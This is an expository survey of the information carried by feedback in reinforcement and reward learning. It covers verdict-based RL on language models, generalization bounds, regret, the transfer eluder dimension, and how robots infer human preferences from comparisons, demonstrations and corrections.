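On the easy and mixed sets, the two methods got different results from the same number of verdicts. This supports those who blame the learning algorithm. It gives less support to Millidge's claim about objectives, and it doesn't show whether richer feedback would have done better than either method.

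### How small the changes are

The results on tiny adapters are weaker support for Millidge than they seem, because small updates fit both sides. A critic can say the model changed little because it received little information, while a defender can say that little change was needed. Testing these explanations requires comparing different kinds of feedback at the same size of update.

Morris and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from verdicts with supervised training on written solutions. On grade-school maths problems, reinforcement learning led by 8 points with 13 trained parameters and by 11 points (95% to 84%) with 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. This supports Millidge's argument, since a model with very few trainable parameters gained more from verdicts than from whole solutions. But someone other than the model wrote those solutions,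 so the gap may partly reflect the source of the text rather than the kind of feedback.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The differences between models fit this guess. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems during pre-training. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones, which would make sense if they already had more behaviours to select from.

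Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put a firmer limit on the size of the change. They wanted to guarantee how well a trained model would do on new problems. A change that fits in C bits is one of at most 2^C possibilities. If C is small compared with the number of training problems, it is unlikely that one of those possibilities would do well on all the training problems by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem gives, for pass-or-fail rewards,

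true success rate ≥ measured success rate − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n the number of attempts at each. In their maths experiment, C was 7,726 bits, m was 456,285 and n was 64. At 95% confidence the penalty is about 8.6 percentage points, with another 2 or so for measuring success on a sample of the problems. If C were 500 times larger, the penalty would be over 100 points and the guarantee would be empty. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), even the smallest ordinary adapter for this model is more than 500 times too big.

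Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the compressed changes took up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. They kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the uncompressed models. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training, so the bits weren't just memorised answers. These sizes assume that the reader of the file already has the original model of 4 billion parameters. They measure the change to a model that is already capable, which is the kind of change Millidge says rewards can make.

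The way the team found these small changes supports the case for richer feedback. They first trained a teacher with ordinary rewards and a much larger adapter. A student with only 3,984 trainable numbers made its own attempts, and the teacher graded every token. The team then rounded each number to one of five values. When they skipped the teacher and trained the small adapter directly on rewards, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average, so an adapter this size learned more from per-token grades than from rewards alone.

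The teacher itself had learned from pass-or-fail rewards, though. Its training had 200 steps of 512 attempts each, so the rewards supplied at most 102,400 bits. That is 13 times what the compressed maths student needed and 30 times what the programming student needed. The rewards contained enough information for the final change, but a small adapter couldn't learn that change as well from rewards alone.

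*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a model's parameters move in almost a straight line during this kind of training. Its method, RELEX, extends the line from the early part of a run to predict later versions of the model without further training. If that works, the later verdicts added little information to the early ones. Millidge could take this to mean that a few bits were enough, and Ord could take it to mean that most of the computing was wasted.

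Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, comes closer to testing the claim about signal and noise. Shiromani measured how much a stage of training changed a model's next-token probabilities, then divided that by the effect of a random weight change of the same size. Two long stretches of pre-training scored 0.78 and 0.95, so they changed the outputs no more than random changes would. Supervised training on examples scored about 5, and reinforcement learning scored between 388 and 1,508. Pre-training had moved the parameters by more than a third of their overall size, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model moved them by about a tenth of a percent.

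This matches Millidge's picture of parameters wandering late in pre-training, but it doesn't prove that rewards cause the contrast. Several kinds of training score lower the further they move a model, so distance may explain part of it. Training on pairs of answers, where a judge has marked the better one, scored between 378 and 22,570, often higher than reinforcement learning. And the scores measure how much the outputs changed, not how much they improved.

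### Learning more from the same verdicts

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, kept the feedback fixed and changed the update rule. In one experiment, a small network guessed which handwritten digit an image from the MNIST dataset showed, and the only feedback was whether the guess was right. Ordinary supervised training would have revealed the correct digit.

The standard policy gradient gives more weight to images that the network already gets right. On average, it multiplies the update each image would get in supervised training by p, the probability of guessing correctly. An image with p = 99% keeps nearly all of its update, while an image with p = 1% keeps only a hundredth. This bias reinforces itself because easy images get easier while hard ones make little progress.

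Osband's fix is to multiply each update by

σ(A × −ln π(action)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here A is the advantage and −ln π(action) is the surprise, which is large when the agent chose an action it had given a low probability. Surprising successes get a weight close to 1, surprising failures close to 0, and unsurprising actions about a half. With no baseline, an image's average push becomes p/(1 + p) times the supervised one, so the ratio between the two images falls from 99 to about 50.

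This modest correction closed roughly half the gap in learning between the standard method and supervised training. More samples alone would not have done the same. Osband computed the update that the standard method would make with unlimited guesses per image, and it still did worse than the new method. Unlimited guesses would reveal every label, so part of the loss comes from the algorithm rather than from missing information.

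Some of the remaining half of the gap may reflect a real shortage of information, because at first, when the network guesses at random among ten digits, a verdict carries 0.47 bits and a label 3.3. The fix also only partly addresses Agarwal's complaint that rare successes deserve larger updates. A one-in-a-million success carries six times as many bits as a one-in-ten success, but with an accurate baseline the fix gives it only about 1.25 times the weight, compared with 1.11 times under the standard rule. The method also did well in Osband's other tests, on sequence reversal and simulated physical control, but these tasks are very different from training a large language model to reason.

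### Expressing a goal and teaching it

This debate is often confused with a separate one about whether a single number is enough to express any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), disputes the claims that maximising one number is the more general approach and that methods which keep several objectives separate are only for special cases.

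Some of this debate now has mathematical answers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that some rational preferences need a second signal, a multiplier on future reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar can't represent the preferences of someone who can't compare two outcomes or won't trade one value against another.

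Whether a scalar reward can express a goal does not determine how fast an agent learns from it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a scalar can always express the goal of acting in a particular fixed way, by giving +1 when the agent takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. That reward would teach quickly, but whoever writes it must already know the right action in every situation. A single reward for reaching the right result may express the same goal and be far easier to write, but the agent would have to do far more work to learn from it.

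An agent guessing at random needs about a million attempts to open the lock with 20 switches if the reward is 1 when the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the reward is instead the number of switches in the right position, the agent can flip one switch at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and open the lock within 21 attempts. Both rewards are single numbers, and the same setting maximises both.

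## How to measure the information in feedback to an agent

Both rewards for the 20-switch lock are single numbers, but an agent needs about a million attempts with one and 21 with the other. Neither the format nor the length of the feedback explains this difference. A page of 2,000 random letters contains about 9,400 bits, but an agent learns nothing from it. A useful measure has to relate the feedback to the agent's goal.

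### Payoff lost while learning

One approach measures how much better a learner does with the feedback, without examining the feedback's contents. Suppose a learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds, and each option gives a reward between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is the total reward of the best single option minus the total reward it received. In the "bandit" setting, named after slot machines, the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. With full information, it sees the reward of every option, just as an investor who buys one stock can look up the prices of the others.

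*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023) gives the standard results for minimax regret, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee against the worst possible payoffs. It grows like √(KT) in the bandit setting and √(T ln K) with full information. A rough argument shows why. A learner that spreads T choices over K options observes each option about T/K times, so its estimate of an option's average payoff is off by about √(K/T). Errors of that size in every round add up to √(KT). With full information, the learner observes each option T times, and the typical error falls to 1/√T. The ln K appears because the largest of K errors is bigger than a typical one.

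At K = 1,000 actions, the bandit learner's regret is larger than the full-information learner's by a factor of √(K/ln K), or about 12. The full-information learner receives 1,000 times as many numbers, so counting bits greatly overstates the benefit. The ratio of regrets understates the savings in rounds, because the bandit learner needs about K/ln K times as many rounds, or 145 times, to bring its average loss per round down to a given level.

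Much real feedback lies between these extremes, because one failure often says something about options the learner didn't try. If a program crashes because a library is missing, every other program that uses the library will crash too. *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) covers the case where the options fall into groups and choosing one option shows the payoffs of its whole group. For groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, the minimax regret grows like

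√(T × [ln(m₁ + 1) + ln(m₂ + 1) + …])

With 1,000 options in ten groups of 100, the regret is about 6.8√T, compared with 31.6√T for the bandit and 2.6√T for full information, ignoring constant factors. Showing the agent a tenth of the payoffs removes most of the gap between bandit and full-information regret. For more complicated feedback patterns, the regret depends mainly on α, the size of the largest set of options in which no option reveals another's payoff. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023) puts the regret between √(αT) and √(αT ln K), up to constants, so the total number of options, K, has little effect.

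Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, connected regret to bits. They defined the information ratio for one round:

Γ = (expected regret)² / (information gained about which option is best)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly a cost per bit. The learner can't gain more information about the best option than its initial uncertainty, the entropy H. If Γ is the same in every round, the regret is largest when the information arrives evenly, and this gives

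total regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T)

The bits in this formula all concern which option is best, so a page of random letters counts for nothing. (Researchers who choose questions to put to people often work with the average number of such bits that a question should bring, its expected information gain.)

Russo and Van Roy applied the bound to Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given everything observed so far. When a payoff depends linearly on d known features of an option, the bound is √(H × d × T / 2), with H in natural logarithms. If ten features determine the payoffs of 1,000 options, the bound is a tenth of what it would be for 1,000 unrelated options. Prior knowledge also lowers the bound, but only by a factor of 1.8 for a learner that has narrowed 1,000 equally likely candidates to 8.

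### How much actions affect the score

Regret measures the whole course of learning. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure for the start of it, called information sparsity. Let Z be the return, the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode. The measure uses the mutual information between the action A and the return, given the state S:

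I(A; Z | S) = average of KL(p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s))

The average runs over the states and actions that the agent's policy produces. Each term compares the distribution of returns after one action with the distribution of returns across all the actions the agent might have taken in that state. A task is ε-information-sparse if no available starting policy gets more than ε bits. The definition covers every starting policy because one that always takes the same action gets zero bits even on an easy task.

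In the programming puzzle, suppose the model reaches line 73 and is equally likely to write a safe division or a faulty one. Programs with the safe division pass half the time, and programs with the faulty one never pass. The overall pass rate is 25%, so the result has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which division the model wrote reduces that to 0.5 bits on average, so the choice carries 0.31 bits of information about the result. A choice between two variable names that make no difference to the result carries 0 bits.

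The difference is much larger for the lock. If the agent picks a whole setting at random as one action, a reward only for opening the lock gives 0.00002 bits, while a reward equal to the number of correct switches gives about 3.2 bits. In a fixed-length task, adding a constant to either reward shifts all the returns by the same amount, so the divergences, and therefore the bits, don't change.

A low value means that the agent's early actions barely affect its returns, so the returns provide almost no information for an update. In a large grid with a reward only at the goal, a randomly moving agent gets zero almost whatever it does. Subtracting the distance to the goal from the reward makes nearly every step affect the return. The paper also suggests giving the agent ready-made sequences of actions, which changes the starting policies, or treating a failed attempt at one task as a success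 at another.

Information sparsity is a better diagnosis than counting non-zero rewards, but it applies to the beginning of training, and a task can become uninformative later. It also ignores everything except the return. Its value is the same whether an agent receives the error message or only a 0, so it can't show how much the message is worth.

### How long an agent can go on being wrong about reward

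In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) built a measure that includes messages. They study an agent that chooses an action, receives a message, and never sees its reward. A hypothesis is a description of the task complete enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback the agent would get. The agent also has a "verifier", which gives each hypothesis a penalty of 0 if a message is consistent with it and a positive penalty if not.

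The transfer eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise an agent that had used all the earlier feedback. More precisely, for two hypotheses η and η′, the excess penalty is the sum of the average penalties that η receives for the messages about the earlier actions when η′ is true, minus the unavoidable minimum. A new action depends on the earlier ones if every pair of hypotheses with an excess penalty of at most ε² also agrees to within ε on the new action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for a single tolerance of at least ε, no action depends on those before it.

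In the paper's main example, the agent must find a hidden chain of reasoning with L steps and S possible choices for each step. It gets a reward of 1 only if every step is right. With 5 steps and 10 choices per step, there are 100,000 possible chains. The last column of the table below shows how many bits of information about the solution the agent gets on average from its first random attempt, if all chains are equally likely.

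| Feedback | Growth of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 choices each | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^L | 100,000 | 0.00018 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 0.52 |
| The correction for that step | L | 5 | 3.7 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 | 16.6 |

The numbers in the third column are orders of growth, not exact counts, but simple strategies need close to that many attempts. An agent that hears only "wrong" has to try the chains one by one. If it is told the first wrong step, it can keep the earlier steps and try another choice at that one, so it fails at most 9 times per step and 45 times in all. With a correction it fails at most five times, once per step, and with the full solution at most once.

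The last column explains most of the differences. Identifying one chain out of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, and dividing 16.6 by the bits per attempt gives about 92,000, 32, 4.5 and 1. A verdict provides very little information here, as critics of outcome rewards argue. The location of the first error adds only about half a bit per attempt, but it cuts the difficulty by a factor of about 2,000. This fits Millidge's view that a few bits can be enough if they concern the right thing.

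The paper also gives an example that matches the lock. If the feedback marks every switch as right or wrong, a single attempt reveals the entire setting, so the dimension is 1.

Rich feedback helps more in these examples than in most real tasks, because they have one correct solution and a checker that always finds the first mistake. The programming puzzle has more than one correct solution and no such checker.

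### Assumptions behind the measure

Xu and colleagues assume that the agent knows how good any action would be if a given hypothesis were true, that the true hypothesis is among those it considers, and that it can tell which hypotheses a message rules out. They also assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis receives a lower average penalty than the one generating the messages. Individual messages can be misleading, and the verifier can misread some of them, as long as the errors don't consistently favour a wrong hypothesis.

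An agent cannot learn from feedback that has no connection to reward. Random text, for example, gives an infinite transfer eluder dimension because it never rules out any hypothesis. Small systematic errors weaken the guarantee. If the true hypothesis can receive an average penalty up to Δ above the minimum, the guarantee gains a term proportional to √Δ × T. At Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the agent could lose a tenth of the maximum reward in every round, however long it trains. An error of δ in the agent's reward estimates adds a loss of order δT.

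The team also proved that, by this measure, learning from rich feedback is no harder than learning from rewards if the agent can tell from the messages when two hypotheses predict different rewards. In that case the transfer eluder dimension, after rescaling the penalties, is at most the ordinary eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. The result covers an error message that comes with a pass-or-fail verdict, since an agent can always ignore the message, but not a vague or flattering critique that replaces the verdict.

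A large dimension is a less reliable sign of how much the feedback helps than a small one. Suppose the feedback always names the best action but gives no information about the rewards of the others. The agent can solve the task after one message, yet the dimension may be infinite because the other rewards remain unknown. Feedback that names the best action can therefore have the same dimension as random text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a measure based on how much information the feedback gives about the best action. Russo and Van Roy's ratio uses a similar quantity.

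### HELiX

The same paper turns the theory into an algorithm called HELiX, short for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration". In each round it does the following:

1. Discard every hypothesis whose average penalty so far is clearly above the lowest.
2. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and take the action that is best under it.

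The second step stops the agent from exploring once the remaining disagreements no longer affect what it should do. This lets HELiX handle feedback that names the best action directly. In the third step, the agent either gets the high reward or learns that the hypothesis was too optimistic.

Under the team's assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors in T, the regret grows at most like

T^(3/4) × √d × (ln N)^(1/4)

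where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is, roughly, the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly: halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. If the penalties are squared errors in predicting a score, the bound improves to order √T, and halving the average loss takes only 4 times as many rounds.

No one can list every hypothesis about a real task, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, to approximate the steps. The model proposed three hypotheses that fitted the history, with an action for each, and then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under all three hypotheses, HELiX chose it. Otherwise, HELiX chose the action with the highest score under any hypothesis.

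The researchers tested HELiX on two games, giving the agent 20 turns in each and keeping a running score that it never saw. In Battleship, the agent had to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, which type. In Minesweeper, it had to uncover the safe squares, using the numbers that show how many neighbouring squares contain mines. HELiX scored higher in both games than the same model reasoning its way to a single action, and by a wide margin in Minesweeper, where the agent has to gather information carefully. It also scored higher than a version without the second step.

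These results support the algorithm more than the measure. Every agent received the same messages, so the games didn't test whether agents learn more from messages than from scores. HELiX also used about four times as many tokens as the simple agent, and the team didn't report how the simple agent would do with the same number of tokens. The assumptions held fairly well, at least in Battleship, where the model's candidates included the true hypothesis in about 96% of steps in ten games that the researchers checked by hand.

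HELiX learns by keeping a record of hypotheses, without changing the model's parameters. Its guarantee doesn't apply to policy gradient methods, which keep no such record.

### Information a learner can use

All these calculations assume a learner that draws every correct conclusion from what it receives. A learner that can't do this can get much less information from the same message. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) analyses this problem for an agent that must discover a user's requirements. A user who rejects a film might write, "I wanted something from the 90s". In the paper's weaker setting, the agent can only detect that this contradicts its current guess of "1980s". In the stronger setting, it can also extract the missing requirement.

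If the agent can only detect contradictions, the number of guesses it must test grows with H, the number of possible requirements. If it can extract a missing requirement with probability p, the number grows like K/p, where K is the number of requirements the user actually has. With 1,000 possible requirements, 5 real ones and p = 0.5, an agent that only detects contradictions must test on the order of 1,000 guesses, compared with on the order of 10 for one that can extract requirements.

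The theorem assumes that the agent sometimes misses a requirement but never extracts a false one. A false requirement could make the agent rule out every film the user would like. The team's algorithm, TRACE, therefore tests each extracted requirement by trying several films that meet it, and adopts the requirement only if none of the replies contradict it. On a film-recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time with at most 20 recommendations, while the best prompting method given the same feedback succeeded 42% of the time. When the researchers corrupted the extracted requirements, TRACE held up better than a method that accepted each one immediately, provided TRACE could still detect contradictions reliably.

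Computing power also limits what a learner can use. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that a learner without the seed can't feasibly distinguish from random noise, although unlimited computing could recover the pattern. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a learner with limited computing can extract from data. It is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that limit. It can be roughly estimated as the area between a network's error curve during training and its final error. Random passwords have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so it can't replace the transfer eluder dimension.

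*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) directly compares the number of bits that feedback delivers with the number a learner uses. In its test, a secret string of bits determines a shorter answer. Each clue gives the parity of some of the secret bits (whether an odd or even number of them are 1), and the learner has to combine the clues. The number of bits the clues deliver can be calculated exactly, because a perfect reasoner's chance of giving the right answer is known exactly. The number of bits used depends on how much probability a trained network gives to the right answer.

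A small network used all the bits delivered by the feedback when the secret was 5 bits long, 84% at 6 bits, 49% at 7, 14% at 8 and none at 11. At 8 bits, it needed an average of about 21 guesses to find the secret, while a perfect reasoner would have needed 1.8. These percentages don't describe large language models, because the network had only 400,000 parameters and a fixed training budget, and four times as much training recovered more bits in three of six separate tasks.

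Yueksel also notes that even for a perfect reasoner, no single number can rank sources of information for every task. For the lock with 20 switches, suppose one source reveals the whole setting with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing, while another always reveals the first switch. Both deliver exactly 1 bit on average. With a single guess, an agent has about a 5% chance of opening the lock using the all-or-nothing source and a 1 in 524,288 chance using the first-switch source. But if the agent must be certain to open the lock within 524,288 attempts, only the first-switch source is good enough.

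Language models also fail to use some of the information in feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry a problem up to ten times. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy the researchers estimated for a model that used all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models did not apply clear and correct advice.

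The explanations still helped a great deal. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the competition problems with them, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the models also failed to make full use of simple verdicts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three different wrong answers identify the right one, yet the models often repeated the same one or two. Most ran on settings that always pick the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. Varying the output and rejecting repeated answers improved the scores but did not close the gap. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

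A learner's ability affects how much it needs feedback and how well it can use it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often models fixed problems in their answers with and without a user's comment. On natural conversations, the comment raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more percentage points, but the comment eliminated 63% of the large model's failures and only 36% of the small one's.

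## How much an answer from a person reveals about what they want

The programming puzzle had a known goal, and feedback only helped the agent reach it, but often the goal is unknown. Suppose a household robot carries tea to someone's desk. The person might want it to go through the hall or the garden, quickly or slowly, chatting or in silence. That makes eight possible goals, and the robot has to work out the right one from what the person does. The measures of feedback described so far apply once the goal is fixed, whereas here the robot is uncertain about the reward function itself.

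### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what else the person could have chosen, and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The person picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for and the sum covers all the options. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time.

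The robot then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each possible reward function, it multiplies its current belief by the probability that someone with those wishes would have made this choice, then rescales the results to sum to one.

In a comparison, the robot shows two trips and the person picks one. If one trip is better by an amount Δ, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) that the person picks it. In a demonstration, the options are all the trips the robot could make, although nobody lists them. Someone who walks slowly and silently through the hall has passed over every other trip. If the person never makes mistakes, each kind of feedback becomes a simple constraint:

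| What the person does | What they could have done | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two trips | Picked the other | This trip is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstrates a trip | Demonstrated any other trip | This trip is at least as good as every other |
| Pushes the robot's arm to a new position | Pushed it somewhere else | The new path is at least as good as the paths other pushes would give |
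| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping here is at least as good as continuing |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Trips that fit it are, on average, at least as good as trips that fit another |

The meaning of an answer can depend on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Earlier experiments also found that people reward and punish a robot according to what they expected of it, so a thumbs-down means "worse than I expected" rather than a reward of −1. The kind of feedback a person chooses can be informative too, since someone who grabs the off switch instead of nudging the robot's arm probably thinks something is badly wrong.

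The robot can also be wrong about which options the person thought they had. If the person didn't know that the garden door was open, taking the hall isn't evidence that they dislike the garden.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by showing that, among all patterns of choice that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, it has the highest entropy. It therefore adds no further assumptions about how people go wrong. But real people may go wrong in consistent ways, which the formula doesn't capture.

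### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a question will bring. It is the mutual information between the goal and the answer:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal)

The second term is the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from the person's mistakes.

If all eight goals for the tea robot are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is 3 bits. It can ask the person to compare two trips that differ only in route, then two that differ only in speed, then two that differ only in chatter. If the person answers perfectly, each comparison yields 1 bit and halves the set of possible goals, from eight to four, then two, then one.

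If the person gives the right answer only 80% of the time, 0.72 bits of the 1 bit in each answer is noise. Each comparison then yields only 0.28 bits, so the robot needs at least 11 answers to gain 3 bits. In practice it needs more, because repeating a question yields less information each time. Asking about the route a second time yields 0.18 bits. If the robot asks each of its three questions nine times and goes with the majority, it identifies the goal 94% of the time, after 27 answers.

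The same person can be reliable on one question and barely better than chance on another, because the formula depends on the gap between the options. Suppose each feature the person likes is worth one point. If they are right 80% of the time when two trips differ by one point, β is 1.39. With that β, they would be right 98% of the time on a three-point difference but only 53% of the time on a difference of a tenth of a point. If both trips are equally likely to be the better one, an answer yields 0.89 bits in the three-point case and 0.003 bits in the tenth-of-a-point case. A robot that keeps asking people to choose between nearly identical trips will therefore learn almost nothing.

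A robot can use this calculation to decide what to ask. It computes the expected gain from each comparison or demonstration it could request and picks the one with the highest gain, perhaps after subtracting a penalty for the person's time.

### When the robot trusts people too much

To calculate the gain, the robot needs a value for β, and a wrong value can mislead it badly. If the tea robot assumes its owner is never wrong, when the owner is actually right 80% of the time, there is a 49% chance that it will rule out the true goal within three comparisons, and no later answer can restore it. A robot that assumes 99% reliability does a little better, but one wrong answer about the route still cuts its belief in the true preference from 50% to 1%, compared with 20% for a robot that correctly assumes 80%.

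Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with simulated people and a robot that had to learn which coloured squares in a grid were valuable. They compared setting β to 1, as many earlier systems had, with fitting it to 20 practice answers in which the person pursued a goal the robot already knew. The robot did far worse with the default than with the fitted value when people were much less reliable than β = 1 implies, but the default did little harm when they were more reliable. The team therefore advises guessing low when β is uncertain.

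The theory behind this advice is partly sound. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the true reward function assigns to their choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The team's other claim, that the true reward function remains a best fit at any assumed β if the person never makes mistakes, isn't true in general. If the person picks a trip that is better by 0.1 points under the true goal and by 1 point under a rival goal, then at an assumed β of 1 the true goal gives that choice a probability of 52% and the rival gives it 73%, so the rival fits better. The simulations showed a related effect: guessing low made the inferred reward values less accurate, although it hardly affected how well the robot behaved.

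Fitting β can also partly make up for consistent biases. The team simulated someone who was short-sighted and cared too much about the most intense moments of a trip. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random, the robot's loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with a complete model of both biases. Fitting did not help with people who were too optimistic, perhaps because no value of β makes the formula match an optimist's behaviour.

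Underestimating how reliably people answer can mislead a robot that also chooses its questions. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued the comparisons and often asked for the wrong kind of feedback. The team then ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference when the robot used only comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

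### Why no kind of feedback is best everywhere

An early test of question selection suggested that it is better to start with demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could ask ten questions about grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, with answers from simulated people who made no mistakes. They repeated the test for 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions quickly, but the gains then levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but narrowed them further. A robot that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

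Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain much of this pattern in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. A single demonstration reveals a lot because it implies that one trip beats all the others from the same starting point. But further demonstrations never reveal which of two poor trips is worse, while comparisons can rank any two trips. The team proves that with unlimited, error-free feedback, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, except in environments where the other feedback already implies every ranking.

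With only five answers of each kind in a small grid, the order changed, and demonstrations left the least ambiguity about the reward. After 15 to 20 answers, comparisons had roughly caught up with demonstrations, but corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range of possible rewards.

The extra information in comparisons doesn't always matter. As long as the tea robot can make its best trip, it doesn't need to know how the others rank. If someone locks the door to the hall and blocks that trip, the robot needs the ranking to choose another.

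People's reliability can reverse the result again. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when they weren't, even with the same β for both. To see how this can happen, suppose the tea robot can make 1,000 different trips. In 992 of them it spills the tea, which scores 0 whatever the person wants. The other eight cover every combination of route, speed and chatter, and score one point for each feature the person likes.

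| Reliability on a one-point difference | One comparison | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 2.75 bits |

A reliable person almost always demonstrates one of the eight good trips, and so answers all three questions at once. A person with 80% reliability spills the tea in 89% of demonstrations because there are so many ways to spill it, and those demonstrations contain no information about the goal. With comparisons, the robot can leave out the spills, but it must choose what to compare and may ask about a difference the person doesn't care about.

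The setting also limits what feedback can reveal. If the building has no garden, no amount of feedback there will show whether the person likes gardens. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose choosing the environments before the questions. They generated 50 grids and kept 10 for testing. With well-chosen environments and questions, the learned reward led to near-perfect behaviour on the unseen grids, while the same number of randomly chosen questions usually left a clear loss in performance. The method relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward and never makes mistakes.

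Despite the theorem about comparisons, they found that randomly chosen emergency stops taught more than randomly chosen comparisons in grids containing lava. The stops came just before the robot entered the lava, which was by far the most important thing to avoid, whereas two random trips rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Comparisons can in principle convey more than stops, but only if someone picks the right pairs.

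*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment. The team simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. For each kind, they trained a model on about 10,000 items of feedback to predict rewards, then trained an agent on those predictions. The two kinds that described groups of situations generally did best, but demonstrations won in a swimming task. Noise harmed some kinds much more than others, and feedback about groups held up well. Averaging the predictions from all six kinds matched the best single kind in one environment and was no better than average in another.

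Giving every kind of feedback the same number of items doesn't make the test equal. A ten-point rating can carry up to 3.3 bits of information, while a choice between two options can carry at most 1, and the items would take people different amounts of effort. Scores for groups of situations may be particularly hard to collect, because people don't naturally think in the groups that a clustering algorithm finds.

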